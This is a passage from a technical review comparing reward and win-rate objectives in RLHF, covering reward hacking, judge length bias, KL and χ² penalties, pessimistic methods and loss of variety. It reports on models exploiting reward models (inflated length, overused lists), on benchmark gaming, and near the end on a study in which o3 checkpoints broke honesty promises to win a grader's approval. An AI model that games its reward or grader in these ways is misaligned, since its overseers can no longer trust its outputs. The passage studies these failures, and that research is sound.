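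Normalising within the group also makes the two kinds of reward more alike. Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation removes their arbitrary scale, which reduces the earlier problem of smaller reward gaps on medical questions. But a group of nearly identical responses can then influence the policy as much as a group with large differences in quality, so the policy may learn from noise.

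Suppose a group contains three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 5, and preferences follow Bradley–Terry. The responses win 14, 37 and 99 per cent of their comparisons with the other two. Normalising these win rates gives training signals similar to those from normalising the rewards.

| Reward | Share of comparisons won | Normalised reward | Normalised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | −0.93 | −1.01 |
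| 1 | 0.37 | −0.46 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.36 |

With only two responses in the group, the normalised signals would be identical. The choice between reward and win rate therefore matters less in this kind of training than one would expect from the formulas, provided that a single score explains the preferences. The two signals can still rank different responses highest when no single score explains the preferences, or when a judge detects a mistake only by comparing two responses side by side.

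## What happens when each objective is optimised hard

Reward and win-rate objectives both rely on scores from a learned model of human preferences, which may be a reward model, a preference model or a judge. These models are most accurate on text that resembles their training data. A policy trained against one for long enough tends to find responses that score higher than people would rate them, a problem known as reward hacking or over-optimisation. The usual sign is that the training score keeps rising while ratings from people or an independent judge start to fall.

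### How each objective goes wrong

A fitted reward has no upper limit, so a single large error can dominate training. Suppose the reference policy writes a particular garbled response once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 20 points above everything else. At τ = 1, RLHF multiplies that response's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the policy then writes it more than 99 per cent of the time. A win-rate objective that uses the same reward model treats the response as a certain winner, which is worth only 0.5 more than an even contest. Even at τ = 0.1, the response's odds grow by a factor of only e⁵, or 148, and the policy writes it about once in 7,000 attempts.

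Win-rate objectives are more vulnerable to a preference model's small mistakes in close comparisons. Suppose the model wrongly raises a response's win rate from 50 to 60 per cent when it includes a bulleted list. An ordinary win-rate objective then rewards adding a list slightly more than fixing a fault that keeps a response's win rate at 90 per cent instead of 99. With RLHF's logit, the fix would count for far more than the list.

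How long a win-rate objective keeps rewarding new tricks, such as adding lists, depends on the opponent. Once a policy beats a fixed opponent 99 per cent of the time, any further trick can add at most one percentage point. In self-play, the opponent learns the same tricks, so the win rate returns to one half and the next trick can raise it as much as the first did. When both sides use lists, lists no longer give an advantage, but a response without one loses 60 per cent of its comparisons, so the policy keeps writing them.

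### Whether preference models prevent reward hacking

In a review of earlier work, Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because their self-play policy easily beat the RLHF policy according to the preference model used in training but only tied with it according to PaLM 2.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. They fitted a reward model and a preference model of the same size to the same comparisons. They trained one policy on the reward model with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and another on the preference model with Nash-EMA, a method from Munos and colleagues that trains a policy against a running average of past policies. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the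 results on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant.

Nash-EMA won 51 per cent of comparisons with REINFORCE on summaries and 71 per cent on the assistant task. However, both policies wrote much longer summaries than those in the training data, and their answers on the assistant task were 40 to 50 per cent longer than those from two methods designed to resist hacking. REINFORCE formatted nearly all its answers as lists, and Nash-EMA did so for more than half.

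These policies exploited flaws in their proxies even though Gupta and colleagues had tuned each method's settings to prevent it. The preference model may have reduced the overuse of lists, but it did not eliminate it, and it did not reduce length. Munos and colleagues' suggestion therefore looks wrong as a general claim. A preference model learns from the same limited data as a reward model and can learn the same biases.

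### Length and judged win rates

Nash-EMA's success on the assistant task depended partly on how responses were judged. When Gupta and colleagues prompted Gemini to judge responses on concision as well as helpfulness, the two hacking-resistant methods did far better against Nash-EMA.

*AlpacaEval* has had the same problem, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction that most researchers now use. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, then uses it to estimate how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.93 to 0.98.

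Length-controlled win rates do not completely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) asked one trained model for answers of different lengths, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent, a range as large as some of the gaps between training methods in the previous section. More generally, developers can game any benchmark that relies on a language-model judge.

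The length correction is also a problem for the view that only winning matters, because researchers who report length-controlled win rates have decided that some of the judge's preferences should not count. The correction uses the method described earlier for inferring a reward to fit a length term to the judge's choices, and then drops that term.

### A preference probability as the reward

A developer can keep the reward model and still limit the damage from extreme scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes *preference as reward* (PAR). PAR replaces a response's score r with the average of σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref ranges over the scores of several responses from the reference policy. This average is the reward model's estimate of the response's win rate over the reference policy, so PAR is a win-rate objective with a fixed opponent.

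Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, using the same reward model with several transformations of its score. The table shows results after one pass through the data. The win rates are length-controlled and measured against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, per cent | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
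| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| The score itself | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of the probability of beating a high reference score | 47.6 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Win probability (PAR) | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the reward within fixed limits, since simple rescaling did nearly as well as PAR. Clipping probably failed because its limits rise with the running mean.

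The contrast between 0.1 and 70.8 per cent exaggerates the advantage of a win-rate objective. Every run in that comparison used a KL coefficient of 0.005, which restrains the policy much more strongly when the reward is bounded than when it is unbounded. When Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with the plain score, the win rate also improved. They acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

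Some of the failures also look more like broken training than reward hacking. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. In one run with a 9B Gemma model, the win rate fell to zero and the reward model's score collapsed too, whereas a policy exploiting the reward model would have kept its high score. PAR prevented the collapse in that run and in one with Llama 3.1 8B, but made little difference for a Qwen model that was already stable. It also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

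Fu and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5-nano, against people in a small test of PAR. Two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of responses and preferred the trained policy's response 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 per cent. The test didn't include policies trained on the plain score.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

The KL penalty is the usual defence against over-optimisation, but KL divergence is a poor measure of how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. In Gupta and colleagues' summarisation experiment, REINFORCE inflated summary length even though it stayed closer to the reference policy than the two methods that did not inflate length.

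Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain the problem. Suppose the reward model's error on a response is e(y), and its mean square over the reference policy's responses is ε². The average error over the trained policy's responses is

E[e(y)], with y drawn from π, = E[(π(y)/π_ref(y)) · e(y)], with y drawn from π_ref.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(C · ε²), where C is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π. Apart from constants, C is the *χ² divergence* between the two policies. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is much less sensitive to responses that are far more common under π than under π_ref.

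Suppose the reward model scores the one-in-a-million garbled response 10 points too high and makes no other mistakes. Then ε² is 0.0001. If the trained policy writes the garbled response a tenth of the time, the reward model overestimates its average reward by 1. C is about 10,000, which gives a bound of 1, while the KL divergence is only 1.06. At τ = 0.1, the KL penalty is about 0.1, far less than the overestimate, and the optimal policy writes the garbled response almost every time. If the developer penalises C instead, with the same coefficient, the optimal policy writes it about once in 20,000 attempts.

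As Fu and colleagues note, Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a stronger KL penalty can fail to solve this when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. A policy can then achieve an enormous average score by occasionally writing a response whose score is far too high, while barely changing its other responses. Win rates don't have this problem, because a response written 1 per cent of the time can add at most one percentage point to the win rate.

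Huang and colleagues' *χ² preference optimisation* (χPO) makes a small change to DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and limits the size of the resulting reward gap. Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the trained policy is nearly as good as any chosen rival policy, and that the number of comparisons needed depends on that rival's C. Without these changes, the number depends on the largest C of any policy the model could represent. The reference policy has a C of 1, so χPO should never do much worse than the policy it started from.

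The guarantee is weak for policies far from the reference. In the Anthropic training run mentioned earlier, C was at least 70 billion. The guarantee also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give the same guarantee for an equilibrium policy under general preferences, because a developer needs data on a policy's rivals as well as on the policy to know that none of them beats it. Assuming a reward has the advantage of avoiding this requirement. A win-rate objective with the reference policy as its fixed opponent avoids it too, because the data already cover that opponent.

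### Drawing too many samples

Best-of-n sampling needs no training, but it can still exploit a reward model's errors. Sriraman and Block proved that it is optimal for win rate when n is well chosen, but they also show that the possible harm from these errors grows with n. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference policy's responses are bad ones that the reward model scores above all others, and the reward model ranks the rest perfectly. Best-of-10 then returns a bad response 10 per cent of the time and wins 82 per cent of comparisons with the reference policy, while best-of-100 returns one 63 per cent of the time and wins only 36 per cent.

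Their remedy is to return a random response from the highest-scoring fraction, such as the top tenth. In this example, that method returns a bad response about 10 per cent of the time and wins about 86 per cent of comparisons, however many samples the developer draws. She still has to choose the fraction, which is no easier than choosing n.

The earlier proof that best-of-n is suboptimal for average reward used rare responses with very high true rewards. Sriraman and Block point out that such responses hardly affect a win rate. That insensitivity is a drawback when a rare response is extremely valuable or harmful.

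### Pessimism about the preference model

Another approach is to assume the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give low scores where it might be overestimating. Without a KL penalty, policies trained on the ordinary reward model hacked it, while those trained on the pessimistic one did not.

Gupta and colleagues found that pessimism can backfire in a preference game. Suppose the data show that y₁ always beats y₂ but contain no comparisons with y₃. A pessimistic reward model gives y₃ a low score, so the policy produces y₁. In a preference game, the opponent can produce y₃, which in the worst case beats both of the others. The only sure way to avoid losing to y₃ is to produce it too, so the pessimistic equilibrium policy does so half the time, although nobody has judged y₃. Gupta and colleagues therefore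 restrict the opponent to responses that the data cover well. They prove that the resulting policy wins at least about half the time against every well-covered policy, with an allowance for uncertainty in the data.

The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy against a preference model that is trained at the same time to lower the policy's win rate. A penalty keeps this model's predictions close to the original model's on pairs like those in the dataset, so it can lower its ratings of unfamiliar responses but not familiar ones. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model. These are the two hacking-resistant methods in the experiments above. The table shows their win rates against the other policies, in per cent.

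| | Summaries, against REINFORCE | Summaries, against Nash-EMA | Assistant, against REINFORCE | Assistant, against Nash-EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 63 | 66 | 54 | 33 |
| PRPO | 58 | 58 | 46 | 24 |

On summarisation, both methods won with summaries about as long as the preferred ones in the data. A reward model and a preference model both worked, so pessimism seems to matter more than the choice between them. The experiments left out the restriction on the opponent because the reference policy was already similar to the data, so they don't test that part of the theory.

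In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues trained a Qwen model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, then continued training each version against a group of reward models. The more conservative the first stage was, the more reward hacking damaged performance on school mathematics in the second. They explain this by first noting that a stronger constraint leaves the policy with less varied responses.

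### Uncertain preferences and bad outcomes

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) worry in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that a small error in a preference model could reverse a narrow majority and so completely change the equilibrium. Their policy maximises its win rate in the worst case over all opponents and all preference probabilities within a distance ρ of the estimates.

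The first test used 60 small games, each with three responses whose majority preferences formed a cycle, with one narrow majority and two large ones. When preferences could shift by the amount the policy was trained for, its worst-case payoff was 0.016 to 0.049 higher than that of an ordinary equilibrium policy in every game. However, policies trained for large shifts did worse on average than the ordinary equilibrium policy when the actual shifts were small.

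In the second test, policies chose among eight continuations of film reviews, and three simulated groups of annotators had different tastes. Ahmed and colleagues varied the groups' shares of the population at random. In every setting, the robust policy was preferred to the ordinary one under at least 77 per cent of these mixtures. Any preference of at least 50 per cent counted as a win, so this figure doesn't show how large the advantage was.

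The third test compared the robust method with Nash-MD on summarisation, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. PairRM supplied the training preferences, and three outside judges compared summaries for 1,000 posts. The table gives the robust policy's win rate in per cent.

| ρ in training | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| 0.05 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 73.2 |

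Five of the six results favour the robust policy, and the sixth is a tie. In this test, ρ = 0.01 allows a 50 per cent preference to shift to about 57 per cent, and ρ = 0.05 to about 66, averaged over pairs. But increasing ρ improved the result by 24 points under one judge and worsened it by 8 under another, so the outcome depends heavily on the judge's preferences. The robust method also trains a separate opponent, which Nash-MD does not, so the results may not come from robustness alone. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the theoretical guarantee.

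An average win rate can also hide very bad results, as in the earlier example of a policy that nearly always loses on one topic out of six. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* addresses this with *risk-sensitive* players, which can give extra weight to their worst results, such as those against the opponent's strongest responses. The payoffs of two such players no longer add up to a constant, but the paper proves that a single model playing against itself can still find the equilibrium. In its experiments, risk-sensitive policies improved on safety without a statistically significant loss in win rate.

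The paper is motivated partly by chatbots that have harmed a small number of vulnerable users, but the version of its framework that it analyses in most detail measures only the risk from variation in the opponent's responses. If 60 per cent of people love an answer and 40 per cent find it harmful, the answer could have a 60 per cent win rate against every opposing response, and the measured risk would be zero. Protecting the minority requires applying the risk measure to variation across people or groups instead. The framework allows this, but the developer must know which group each preference came from.

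### Loss of variety

Hard optimisation can also reduce the variety of a model's responses. Without a KL penalty, every objective can produce a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, though an equilibrium policy does so only when there is a Condorcet winner or a tie. With a penalty, the optimal policy under either kind of objective keeps equally good responses in the same proportions as the reference policy, so in theory it loses no variety that people value.

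In practice, stand-ins rarely give two responses exactly the same score. Suppose a reward model gives one of two equally good poems a 51 per cent chance of being preferred to the other. At τ = 0.01, a reward objective multiplies the odds of producing that poem rather than the other by about 55, while a win-rate objective with a fixed opponent multiplies them by at most about 2.7. A win-rate objective therefore preserves more variety at the same τ, though much of this is because the policy moves less from its starting point overall.

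Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study the same problem in mathematics and programming, where it is called *sharpening*. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but often reduces the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. One remedy is to maximise the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Matrenok and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary training with a different KL coefficient for each problem,

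τ / (k · (1 − p)^(k−1)),

where p is the optimal policy's success rate on that problem. With k = 4, the coefficient is 250 times τ when p = 0.9 and about a third of τ when p = 0.1. Training therefore mostly leaves easy problems alone and concentrates on hard ones. The developer can estimate the coefficients once, from the reference policy's answers, and then needs only one new answer per problem at each step.

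On a 2026 mathematics competition, models trained with k above 1 usually gained less on the first attempt than ordinarily trained models but overtook them when given more attempts. Results on programming problems were similar.

They also solve the case where the reward is a response's win rate over the reference policy, and from this one can calculate how much the added variety lowers the win rate of a single response. Suppose there are no ties and the better response always wins. With k = 4 and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 0.40. A single response from it wins 70 per cent of the time, and the best of four wins 95 per cent. An ordinary win-rate objective with the same KL divergence would give 75 and 93 per cent. The policy gains variety partly by continuing to produce weaker responses. About 26 per cent of its output comes from the worse half of the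 reference policy's range, compared with 15 per cent under the ordinary objective.

That trade-off is good when a program can check four answers and keep the right one. It is less attractive in conversation, where a user normally sees one answer. Matrenok and colleagues did not test the method on human preferences. A policy that gives four different weak answers would not satisfy a user who wants several good ones to choose from.

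### What winning leaves out

Even a perfect model of people's preferences would not show whether a response is true. Suppose a patient asks about a drug dose and most readers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, because they can't tell which is right. An accurate reward model will score the wrong answer higher, and an accurate preference model will predict that it wins. Fu and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that RLHF can make incorrect answers more convincing.

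Win rates are also a poor measure of rare harm. If one in a thousand of a policy's answers is dangerous, and those answers always lose, they lower its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Developers therefore need separate tests for accuracy and safety, whichever objective they use.

A model may learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents stating that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete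 only by breaking a promise to be honest.

A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, but 9 per cent when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More reinforcement learning apparently made the model more responsive to what the documents said the grader rewards. In a separate test, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tasks shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

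Højmark and colleagues do not compare reward objectives with win-rate objectives on this question, and we know of no study that does. Both objectives reward a favourable verdict, so we see no obvious reason to expect either to be immune. A developer could find out by training one copy of a model on a reward model's scores and another on win rates computed from the same scores, then giving both Højmark and colleagues' test.
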